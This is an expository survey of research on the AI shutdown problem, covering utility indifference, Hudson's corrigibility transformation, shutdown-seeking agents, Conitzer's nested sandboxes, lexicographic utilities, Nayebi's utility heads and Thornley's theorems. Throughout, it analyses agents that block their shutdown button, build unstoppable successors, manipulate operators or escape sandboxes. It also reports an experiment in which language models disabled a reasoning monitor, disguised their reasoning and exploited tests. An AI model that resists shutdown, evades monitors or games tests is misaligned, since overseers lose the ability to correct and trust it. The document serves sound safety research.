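Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues states that once the agent has seen the button pressed, it chooses its final action exactly as an agent with only U_S would. The theorem follows from the argument about circularity.

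Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Here v_N(a1) means the average of U_N over all the observations that do not show a press, since the agent may now observe other things besides the button. Given any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher v_N. The proof takes one line, because the offset makes the average utility after a press equal to v_N as well:

EU(a1) = P(not pressed; a1) × v_N(a1) + P(pressed; a1) × v_N(a1) = v_N(a1)

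The probability of a press drops out, so the agent will not give up any normal-goal value, however little, to change it.

Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N agent would if it believed nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it goes on acting like a U_N agent. Planning as if the button won't be pressed is why the agent leaves it alone, but it also means the agent plans badly for the case where someone does press it.

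### No effort to keep successors stoppable

Theorem 6 shows that the agent prefers a first action that is better under U_N to one that is better if a shutdown follows, however small the first advantage and however large the second. In the earlier example, an obedient successor gave a v_N of 9.5 and a shutdown value of 8, while a disobedient one gave 10 and 0. The offsets are 1.5 and 10, so even after a press the agent gets 9.5 with the obedient successor and 10 with the disobedient one, and it builds the disobedient one. On the building site, the offsets are 6 and −3, which no single constant could provide. The fast plan without safety stops scores 10 and the other plan scores 7, so the agent chooses the fast plan even if a press is almost certain.

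Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to write control software for heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely after the shutdown button is pressed would take a little extra time or computing power, and the agent will not spend it, even if failing to halt has very low utility under U_S. They argue that this follows from requiring the agent to behave precisely like a U_N maximiser until the press. Such an agent must take any small gain under U_N, and stopping has no value under U_N. They add that the version in Armstrong's 2015 paper avoids this failure, but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

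### Linking a press to bad luck

The second fault appears when the agent can make a press depend on something else it observes. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average of U_N without a press is 10. The offset gives the agent the same 10 after a press. Building the arm therefore scores 10 against 5 for watching, and the agent would give up almost 5 units of utility to have it built. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent behaves as though the arm had prevented this.

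The distortion grows as the best outcome becomes less likely. The lottery plan, which scored 75 under fixed weights, scores the full 100 here. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to take wild gambles and get itself shut down in all but the best cases. If it cannot reach the button, it may commit to doing something destructive whenever the outcome falls short, so that people press the button for it. The offset made the agent count harm that came whether or not a press followed, but it misses harm that is done only after bad luck and always followed by a press, because it averages U_N only over cases without a press.

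Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest a possible remedy in counterfactual reasoning, which Olah and Taylor used in their causal proposal. Soares and colleagues think the neglect of successors will be harder to fix, because compensating the agent for losses under U_S is central to the method.

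### The five requirements

The first requirement, shutting down after a press, holds by Theorem 3, but only for the parts of the system the agent can still stop. The fifth, maximising U_N otherwise, holds if it means maximising U_N on the assumption that nobody will press. Many of the resulting choices are poor even under U_N when evaluated with the agent's real probabilities.

With the coin, the agent violates both requirements about the button. Building the arm violates the third, which forbids causing a press. For the second, suppose an arm already exists that presses the button if the coin lands *heads*. If the arm stays and the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed tails, so leaving the arm in place scores 0 and removing it scores 5. The agent therefore removes the arm, which violates the second requirement by preventing a press.

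This matters more when people, rather than a coin, decide whether the button is pressed. The programmers do not trust U_N, and they will want to press the button when the agent is achieving something that wrongly gets a very high score under U_N. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees this has an incentive to change the programmers so that they no longer want to press it. Dropping the third requirement, as Thorstad does, would allow the arm that presses after tails, but his version still forbids agents to prevent shutdown requests.

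Theorem 6 shows that the fourth requirement fails outright. Koen Holtman, who later tested a related correction in simulations, also singles out this failure in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019).

### Choosing what to compare

*Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes all the indifference methods as corrective rewards. Each gives the agent a reward equal to the difference between two expected values, so that it neither resists nor seeks the change. The result depends heavily on which two values the designers compare.

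Carey tries a very simple version in his game with a safe and a risky task. The reward for shutting down equals what the machine expects when it reaches the button. This makes the machine indifferent once it is there, but does not necessarily remove its incentive to go around the button or to turn itself into a machine without one. In one of his cases, the human cannot avoid the loss of 50 whatever she recommends, and her average result is negative. Carey calls this version brittle and suggests setting the reward to what the machine would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

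*Indifference utility functions* removes the agent's incentive to press after tails by changing the bonus. It supposes that a press almost always switches the agent to its new goal but occasionally fails to. The bonus is what the agent would expect under the old goal if somebody pressed the button *and the switch failed*, instead of if nobody pressed it. If the agent builds an arm that presses after tails, every press comes after tails, where the old goal is worth 0. The bonus is therefore 0, and the arm scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If building the arm lowers the score at all, the agent doesn't build it. Like Armstrong's 2010 method, this one compares cases that have the same bad luck.

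The correction still subtracts the expected value of the new goal, so it gives the agent no more reason than before to build obedient successors. Yudkowsky's warning about bombs, reported in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, also applies here, because the agent plans for the rare cases in which people press the button and nothing happens.

### When indifference would be enough

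Carey and Everitt ask under what conditions an indifferent agent would leave people in control. They call a person *vigilant* if she requests a shutdown whenever she expects, given what she knows, to be worse off if the agent continues. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it obeys shutdown requests, makes sure the person is vigilant, and is cautious in the sense given earlier. They prove that such an agent never leaves her with an expected utility below zero, the level they treat as neutral.

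Utility indifference produces a weaker form of this property under four conditions:

1. Every first-stage policy that does best by the normal goal, assuming no shutdown request, leaves the person vigilant.
2. After any such policy, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, both a request and no request remain possible.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down causes the person no expected loss.

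The designers must also make the penalty for failing to shut down large enough. In the weaker form, the agent obeys the requests people actually make, but it might not obey requests they would make only in other circumstances.

The third condition keeps the averages in the offset defined, which is also one reason Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement. The other three assume much of what a designer would want the method to achieve. For example, the second requires that the agent's ordinary work never lead it to build a successor that cannot be stopped, because the offset gives the agent no reason to avoid building one. For Taylor's causal version, Carey and Everitt need only assume that *some* obedient policy exists, because the agent in that version gives weight to what happens after a request and so keeps itself able to obey.

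They also describe a case in which both versions fail. An operator would prefer a shutdown half the time, and she asks for one exactly when she wants it unless the agent manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask. Manipulation also raises the agent's reward under its normal goal, so the agent manipulates her and then follows her instructions. Her expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down at once would have given her 0. Like the false progress report, the manipulation serves the normal goal directly, and indifference to the button does not discourage it.

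### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted in 2025, also scores actions by what they would be worth without interference from the button. Utility indifference looks at the cases in which no press comes. Hudson instead considers what an action would be worth if the agent could refuse any order that did come. The method applies to updates of any kind, including a shutdown, and has no separate U_S. It works in three steps:

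1. Each action gets a second part, in which the agent accepts or refuses any update sent through an official channel. Refusing costs nothing.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused. This prediction is its reward, whether or not it does refuse.
3. The agent receives a small bonus for accepting.

The first step makes other ways of preventing an update pointless, because an agent that can freely refuse gains nothing by working to block the button. The next two steps remove the reason to refuse. The agent is also *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the reward for its present choice, which it receives before the action takes effect. It therefore has no later rewards to protect by staying as it is.

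With a bonus of 0.1 in the three-action example, the default action is worth 10 if the agent refuses updates and 10.1 if it accepts them. Blocking the button is worth at most 9.1, so the agent takes the default action and accepts a shutdown if one comes. The arm that presses the button after tails is still worth no more than 5, because the agent predicts the arm's results as if the agent would refuse that press and carry on, so tails still counts as 0.

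If an agent could block updates without losing any expected utility, doing so would tie with its best action, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that sabotage always lowers the agent's expected utility at least slightly. Hudson also notes that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect of its work, and may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. The main theorem assumes that an action's consequences don't depend on which goal the agent has, except possibly for whether that goal survives.

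Getting the agent to build obedient successors requires an extension to the method. The agent imagines that it could refuse updates on behalf of its successors too, so their obedience no longer counts against them. It also receives a penalty, larger than anything it could gain, for any action that creates an agent without the same property. In the earlier example, this would rule out the disobedient successor worth 10 and leave the obedient one worth 9.5. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson does not fully define them. If the list omitted a way of building a disobedient successor, the agent would still prefer that successor by 10 to 9.5. Soares and colleagues objected to penalty terms for the same reason.

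Hudson tested the method in a small grid world where an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile would shut the agent down with probability 0.9 unless the agent had first pressed a button to disable it. Only one of the tiles counted as an official channel. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted an official shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the highest rate possible given the tiles' shutdown probability. An ordinary agent did so in 6% of runs, and an agent given a large reward for accepting did so in 9%. Agents that could not refuse official orders never accepted one in this setting, and they disabled the official tile in 62.5% of runs.

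A further experiment gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could answer if it found they intended to cheat. When the prompt also told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When it described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to exploit the tests 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts. The experiment changed only the prompt. Hudson expects models to learn the transformed goal more robustly if they are trained on it, but has not yet tested this.

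## Ranking shutdown or obedience above the task

An agent with utility indifference gives up nothing to make its shutdown safe. A designer could instead give shutdown or obedience *lexical priority* over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for any loss in the higher goal. A dictionary orders words the same way, putting every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

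Researchers have proposed two different goals for the top of the ranking. If the top goal is *being shut down*, the agent tries to switch itself off even when nobody has pressed the button. It works only if it can't switch itself off or if working is the quickest way to get shut down. If the top goal is *obeying the button*, the agent shuts down when the button is pressed and works otherwise.

### An agent that wants to shut down

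In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown. This goal is not useful to people, but it is safe and easy to reach. The designers put barriers between the agent and shutdown, and remove them in return for work.

For example, people could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and promise to open it once the agent finishes its tasks. The agent can either do the tasks or try to break the code. Suppose it values shutdown at 1 and everything else at 0, believes people will keep their promise with probability 0.95, and would forfeit the promise by trying to break in. If it has a 2% chance of breaking the code, it does the tasks. If it has learned to hack and has a 99% chance, it tries to break the code so that it can switch itself off.

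The barrier should match the capability the designers fear. If they worry about internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website, and if they worry about a robot escaping from a locked room, they can put the button outside the door. They can even command the agent not to shut down, so that it reaches its goal only if it learns to disobey. The goal then works as a tripwire, because an agent that acquires the capability shuts itself down and alerts its makers.

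Unlike Soares and colleagues, Goldstein and Robinson accept an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown, because they expect shutdown to be easier to specify than human welfare and to be the same goal for every task. Shutdown could mean that the agent's use of computing power falls below a threshold. Designers could train the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to keep the exact balance that utility indifference requires.

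Training could still instil the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that comes to value pressing the button and disables the button so that it can keep pressing it, and another that tries to shut down as many times as possible. An agent that regarded all its copies and similar systems as itself might try to destroy the whole world to ensure that none of them was still running. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against people permanently disabling it while it was off.

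They also concede that the agent may not be corrigible. It may resist losing its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. On successors, they argue that an agent building a helper faces the same risks as people building an agent, and so has reason to make the helper safe, probably by giving it a shutdown goal too. This is persuasive only for helpers that might delay the agent's own shutdown, because what a helper does afterwards makes no difference to an agent that values only being off.

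### A safety valve between two sandboxes

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops two forms of the proposal. In the first, people tell the agent to shut down and, if it fails at that, to do its task. In the second, they give it only the shutdown goal and promise to switch it off once it has done the task reasonably well.

An agent able to shut itself down might still do damage first. It might launch other AI systems to make sure that its shutdown had succeeded, or rearrange the world to favour its plan. Conitzer therefore wants the quick and harmless way out to be the easiest. He places the agent inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is just strong enough that an escape would begin to worry the designers, who make the outer one as strong as they can. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between the two.

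Each dangerous capability needs its own exit from the inner sandbox. For internet access, the designers could set up a public website and shut the agent down as soon as it visited the site. For manipulation, they could set puzzles about what other people think and open the sandbox once the agent solved them. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the operators, or the agent might do that first.

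The wording of the goal matters too. An agent whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it and keep running. If its only goal is to shut down, it might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

With ordinary tripwires, people monitor a system for signs of danger, and a capable system may hide those signs. Conitzer's agent has no reason to hide them, because setting off the tripwire serves its goals. His design also does not depend on people recognising that an AI has become dangerous, or on their willingness to stop using it once they do.

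He offers an informal theorem that people who follow this method will never create a dangerously capable AI. It rests on four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of capabilities, some weaker set is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous system, the developers test one with capabilities in between.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

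The conclusion follows because any dangerous system would have had a weaker predecessor whose shutdown ended the project. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and uses the theorem mainly to show how much has to go right. He does not even claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods could never make things worse, since an AI that escaped might be good for people. Ruling out that case requires also assuming that people would want any system with worrying capabilities shut down.

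### Harm as a way of earning a shutdown

An agent that wants to shut down could misbehave until people switch it off, as an agent with the switch combination does when the shutdown payoff is too high. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two risks: the agent's manipulation might hurt people, or people might shut it down so often that it is useless.

Their main reply is that misbehaviour reveals a badly designed barrier, and that the agent's shutdown gives people a chance to design a better one. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its makers can change the next version so that it no longer gains by doing this. They argue that a critic would have to show that effective barriers are impossible to defeat the whole approach. But this reply assumes that the first failure is mild. People may not get a second attempt if an agent can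 do something much worse than draw disturbing pictures.

They also suggest a *slow shutdown* for agents that misbehave. People would cut the agent's computing power until it was almost off and could no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. Suppose honest work earns a prompt shutdown with probability 0.95, and doing harm that alarms people earns a slow one with probability 0.99. If the agent values a slow shutdown half as much as a prompt one, honest work is worth 0.95 and harm 0.495, so it chooses honest work. If it cares only about eventually being shut down, harm is worth 0.99, so it chooses harm. The designers must therefore make the agent dislike delay. They must also make the reward for good work dependable, because the agent compares it with how reliably people react to bad behaviour.

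Developers could also use shutdown-seeking agents only during development. After testing their methods on these agents, they could build agents with ordinary goals for public use. Users would not have to deal with agents trying to get switched off, but Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed systems would have no tripwire.

Conitzer treats manipulation as another dangerous capability for which the agent needs an exit. If the agent can manipulate people but can't leave the inner sandbox, the designers have made that sandbox too strong. This approach prevents the harm if the designers correctly judge which abilities the agent will gain first, but he admits they may get some of these judgments wrong.

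### Conitzer's own objections

Several of Conitzer's objections concern the people using the valve. After an agent shuts itself down, its developers may simply strengthen the inner sandbox and turn it back on. If they do this repeatedly, perhaps in competition with other developers, they end up with an agent that stays inside only until it can break through both sandboxes or get human help. Studying the shutdown before restarting would be safer, but the developers might still miss a dangerous capability they had not anticipated.

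A problem could also arise if an agent works reliably for years, people come to depend on it, and it then finds a way to shut down. People could return to an earlier model, but if a widely publicised discovery made the shutdown possible, earlier models might now be able to shut down too. Conitzer therefore recommends shutdown methods that an agent either finds right away or never finds.

The agent may not pursue its instructions in the order given. A language model trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had done its secondary task as well as possible, making major changes to the world in the meantime. A more capable agent might begin to care about survival for its own sake.

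Conitzer describes an agent that wants only its own shutdown but helps other AIs shut down first. Under some decision theories, its choice to help is evidence that similar agents will help too, which makes its own shutdown more likely. Designers might prevent this by specifying that the agent must be shut down without help from other AIs. Conitzer accepts that the case may seem fanciful for today's systems, but the valve is meant for AI that thinks at least as broadly as people do.

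### Why a penalty for blocking can be outbid

Instead of making shutdown attractive, designers can try to make disobedience unattractive, most obviously by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent blocks its shutdown button. This invites the search for loopholes described earlier. Soares and colleagues also object that restraints which look solid to their makers may not hold a smarter-than-human agent. They think it unwise to build a system "that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

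Even if blocking is defined perfectly, the penalty for it has a fixed size. A penalty of 40 deterred the earlier paperclip agent because disconnecting its switch would have gained it only 25 paperclips. Suppose the agent later runs a factory ten times as large. Disconnecting the switch now yields 950 − 40 = 910, against 700 for leaving it alone, so the agent disconnects it. A penalty above 250 would deter the agent until the factory expanded again. Unless the task's utility has an upper limit, no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

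If an agent gives obedience lexical priority over its task, no number of paperclips can compensate for disobedience. However, the agent can still exploit whatever the definition of obedience leaves out.

### From a large bonus to a strict ranking

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, derive a strict ranking from a simple model. A person tells the agent either to shut down or to stay on. The agent then chooses whether to shut down and what to do about its task. They set three conditions:

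1. After an instruction to shut down, the agent never prefers to stay on.
2. After an instruction to stay on, it never prefers to shut down.
3. Its preferences about the task do not depend on whether it shuts down, and its preferences about shutting down do not depend on the task.

If the set of task options is finite and the agent's preferences are consistent, the third condition means the agent's utility can be written as one number for its shutdown choice plus another for the task.

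Suppose the task number ranges from 0 to 10. To meet the first condition whatever is at stake in the task, shutting down must score more than 10 above staying on. To meet the second, staying on must score more than 10 above shutting down. No fixed pair of numbers does both. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result, which is that the first two conditions can hold together only if the score for shutting down depends on the instruction. In other words, the agent should get its bonus for following the instruction, whatever the instruction is. A bonus of 11 produces these totals:

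| Instruction | Total if the agent stays on | Total if the agent shuts down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on | 11 to 21 | 0 to 10 |
| Shut down | 0 to 10 | 11 to 21 |

The worst obedient choice scores 11 and the best disobedient choice scores 10, so the agent always obeys and does the task as well as the instruction allows.

An agent that learns from examples of human choices can easily miss this result, though Benavoli and colleagues grant that it may look obvious. If the examples leave out which instruction the person had given, the agent learns whichever choice was more common, and then always prefers either shutting down or staying on. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the bonus into the agent and having it learn only the task values.

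The bonus for obeying must exceed everything the agent could gain by disobeying. A bonus of 11 is enough for one task worth up to 10, but with three such tasks the agent could gain 30 by disobeying. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the agent would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

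Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a *lexicographic utility*, an ordered pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the agent follows the instruction and 0 otherwise. The second is the value of the task, which the agent uses only to break ties in the first. Obeying with a task value of 3, written (1, 3), beats disobeying with a task value of 1,000,000, or (0, 1,000,000), but loses to (1, 8). Such a utility is *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of small gains in task value adds up to the gain from obeying.

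The paper states that the pair represents the same preferences as the sum with a large enough bonus. The word "requires" in its title is therefore too strong for a fixed list of tasks with known limits, because a finite bonus leads to the same choices. The strict ranking is necessary only when the total value of the tasks has no limit.

The model also assumes that the agent can't affect whether it is told to shut down. "Blocking" in this model means staying on after the instruction, but in the three-step model the agent can affect whether the instruction comes at all. In the example with three first actions, an agent that ranks obedience first would obey after any of them, so all three tie on obedience and the task decides between them. If the task is worth nothing after a shutdown, the default action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, blocking the button is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and pressing it is worth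 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The agent therefore blocks its button to make the instruction less likely, though it would still obey if told to shut down. It would also block the button under the switch combination with a shutdown payoff of 0.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time. Following Thornley, they mention that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. To prevent this, designers would have to rank both the agent's response to an order and its treatment of the button above the task.

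### Nayebi's five scores

Aran Nayebi does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has five separately defined scores, called utility heads, in order of importance:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets 1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
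3. **Truthfulness.** It gets 1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing the expected values of a varied set of other objectives, compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.** This is the ordinary utility, which has to lie between −B and B for some known number B.

Nayebi describes the combination as lexicographic, but the agent actually maximises a weighted sum. The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower-ranked scores cannot outweigh the higher-ranked ones. For example, if B is 10 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet the paper's conditions. The agent would lose 2 × 73 = 146 by acting without approval and could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on truthfulness, impact and the task together, so it waits.

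This works only if the limit on task utility is correct. If the agent found a plan worth 20 instead of the supposed maximum of 10, the possible gain would rise to 155, which could make acting without approval worthwhile. The weights are in effect finite penalties, which a large enough gain can exceed. Nayebi assumes that task utility is bounded, which rules out such gains.

For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch as it is, tell the truth, keep side effects to a minimum, and do the task as well as these allow. This result depends partly on the rules of the game. If the agent waits and the person answers "off", the game moves to a shutdown and the agent has no further choice, so it can escape an order only by not waiting for one.

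Nayebi also considers an agent that has learned its scores imperfectly or plans badly. The probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or causing an irreversible side effect) is then at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 3, so a total error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 3%. Keeping the error that small is demanding when a single score can contribute 73 points, but wider gaps between the weights would allow a larger error for the same failure probability.

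Nayebi proves that an agent can be obedient without being beneficial, and vice versa. To guarantee that people do not end up worse off in a single round, the paper borrows Carey and Everitt's assumptions that the person is vigilant, as they define the term, and that an immediate shutdown causes no expected loss.

The guarantees for several rounds are much weaker than they first appear, because they hold only for an agent that heavily discounts later rewards. The theorem requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed anything the agent could gain from later rounds. One of these margins can be no larger than the weight on low impact, while the first four weights add up to more than four times that weight. With these values, the formula requires the agent to value a reward one round away at less than 1/9 of an immediate one, and a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81. Such an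 agent gives little weight to whether anybody presses its button in later rounds, so the theorem hardly covers the long-term planning that makes an agent want to tamper with its button.

The guarantee of net benefit over several rounds holds only if the error is zero. Its formula allows a positive error only if the task's worst expected value is greater than B, which is impossible because B is defined as the task's maximum possible value.

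Successors meet the fourth requirement from Soares and colleagues by definition, because creating a new agent copies all five scores into it. Nayebi proves, by a reduction to the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), that no general procedure can determine whether an agent rewritten by an attacker will ever misbehave. A procedure can still check the agent's behavior over a limited number of steps.

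### When the agent can never be sure enough

Under a strict ranking, even a tiny change in the chance of disobedience outweighs the whole task. Suppose an agent ranks obedience first and believes that its shutdown mechanism has a 1% chance of failing. Each hour of checking halves that chance but takes the place of work worth 10. After ten hours the chance is about 0.001%, and another hour would still lower it. No amount of work can make up for skipping that reduction, and the chance never reaches zero, so the agent keeps checking and never starts its task.

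Soares and colleagues warn of this repeated checking in a footnote. The agent could also gather hardware, guards or money to protect the button.

Giving obedience a finite weight keeps the agent from checking forever. If obedience is worth 10,000, the first hour of checking is worth 50, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25. The agent checks for three hours and then goes to work, leaving a 0.125% chance of failure. But it would also disobey for a gain of more than 10,000 from the task. Designers who choose a weight have to decide how much reliability the agent may give up for the task, while a strict ranking avoids that decision by not letting it give up any.

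Goldstein and Robinson call the same pattern *entrenchment*. An agent that has to make at least 1,000 paperclips may make a million and be 99.999% sure of success, yet still gain by making more in case it is wrong. They argue that a shutdown goal is less vulnerable, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing more. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since an agent that is thinking about the question is still running.

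These arguments do not cover what the agent does before it shuts down. If it fears it will have only one attempt, it might try to disempower people first so that they can't interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that a takeover is likely to meet resistance, so an ordinary attempt at shutdown is more reliable. They add that people who notice a takeover can let the agent shut down instead. Their reply depends on a judgment about probabilities. If the agent believed that some dangerous preparation would raise its chance of shutting down from 99% to 99.5%, it would have reason to make that preparation.

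Conitzer considers an agent that spends all its time looking for a way out instead of doing its task. He thinks designers can make giving up and working the agent's best choice after a short while. This is possible if the agent must complete the task to earn shutdown, because missing the deadline means losing the promised shutdown. But if the task is a separate goal ranked strictly below shutdown, even a one-in-a-billion chance of escape keeps the agent searching. Conitzer recommends exits that an agent finds either right away or never, but in that case they would help only if the agent became certain that further attempts were hopeless.

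Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each option makes it certain whether the agent obeys. Without that assumption, their strict ranking and their bonus of 11 can lead to different choices. Suppose one option guarantees obedience with a task value of 8, and another gives a 99.9% chance of obedience with a task value of 10. With the bonus, the first is worth 19 and the second 20.989, so the agent takes the second, whereas under a strict ranking it takes the first.

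They do see the danger in another rule, "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so an agent that ranks this rule first might refuse to drive. They consider shutdown more tractable because the order is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. This preparation makes a shutdown safer but can't reduce the chance of a failed shutdown to exactly zero.

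Nayebi's second score is the most direct answer to the footnote. It penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, so the agent gains nothing by making a reliable switch more reliable. But repairing a broken switch also changes that chance, so it brings the full penalty. The agent could still report the fault, which is the minimum that Soares and colleagues ask of a corrigible agent.

Small changes remain hard to handle. With the weights above, an agent that lowers the chance that the switch works by 0.1 percentage points loses only 0.043 under the second score, which a slight improvement in the task could outweigh. For the low-impact score, Nayebi suggests two ways to handle small effects. One is to round every effect up to a minimum size, but almost any useful action has some side effect, so the agent might then prefer to do nothing if that is an option. The other is to ignore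 effects below a margin. Because the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, it could then make a hundred changes of 0.1 percentage points each without a penalty, even if together they made a safeguard 10 percentage points less reliable.

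## How far the problem extends beyond the toy model

Most of the agents so far weigh utilities by probabilities, but building an agent that chooses in some other way may not avoid the problem. An agent that strictly ranked its response to an order above its work, but did not rank its treatment of the button, still blocked the button. Thornley asks how little we must assume about an agent for such behaviour to follow. His three theorems require only that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, whereas Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximise expected utility.

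He offers the theorems as a guide for designers. An agent that is guaranteed not to tamper with its button must violate at least one of the conditions. Designers can therefore ask of each condition whether they could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would keep humans in control of the button.

### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a press at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9 for these options, as in the earlier example. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Its choice affects only these probabilities, so tampering carries no penalty, whereas in the earlier example it carried a penalty of 1.

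The theorem has six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence.* Whether the agent prefers one prospect to another does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. *Backward Induction.* The agent thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to choose or receive afterwards.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent has no objection to tampering as such. Two histories that differ only in whether it tampered are equally good.
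4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If two prospects are equally good, moving probability from one to the other within a gamble makes no difference.
5. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble with a higher chance of X, and Y otherwise, to one with a lower chance of X.

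Thornley also assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action it likes less than another available action. He then proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

Suppose the agent prefers carrying on to being shut down. Each of the three actions can lead to either outcome. The agent does not care what it did to the button, so carrying on after tampering is exactly as good as carrying on after leaving the button alone, and the same is true of being shut down. By transitivity, the agent prefers carrying on to shutdown whichever action it took. Better Chances then implies that a 90% chance of carrying on is better than a 60% or a 10% chance. Because the agent thinks one step ahead, it sees that preventing a press offers the 90% chance, so it chooses to prevent one. If the agent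 instead prefers being shut down, the same argument shows that it chooses to cause a press.

The strength of the preference doesn't matter here. Under the switch combination, a payoff of 8 for shutting down was safe when the best normal outcome was worth 10 and tampering lowered utility by 1. If tampering doesn't lower utility, preventing a press is worth 9 + 0.8 = 9.8 and leaving the button alone is worth 6 + 3.2 = 9.2, so the agent prevents the press. It would still do so if the payoff for shutting down were 9.99.

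Thornley sees little hope in giving up most of the six conditions. An agent without Backward Induction would not look even one step ahead, and one without Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Useful agents might violate Transitivity, or the condition about shifting probability between equally good prospects, but he finds it hard to see how this would make them easier to shut down.

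### How often the agent will have a preference

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's Second Theorem concerns how often an agent can lack such a preference.

It adds a condition called *Completeness*, under which the agent, given any two prospects, either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If they are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. But someone who cannot choose between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea may still be unable to choose when the sea trip becomes £10 cheaper. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*, and Completeness rules it out.

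Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can have a short life or a long one and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3, it must prefer the long life with 4 to the short one with 3, and the short life with 3 to the long one with 2. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

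Thornley admits that the example is too precise, because an agent could be useful without such orderly preferences. But the more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes of its work, the fewer exact ties it can have. The theorem doesn't show which outcomes the agent will prefer or how often it will be in a position to act on those preferences.

### What a patient agent will pay

In practice tampering takes time, energy or computing power, which gives the agent a reason to leave the button alone. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to tamper with the button. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and assumes that the agent judges a history only by its utility at each step and the timing of any button press.

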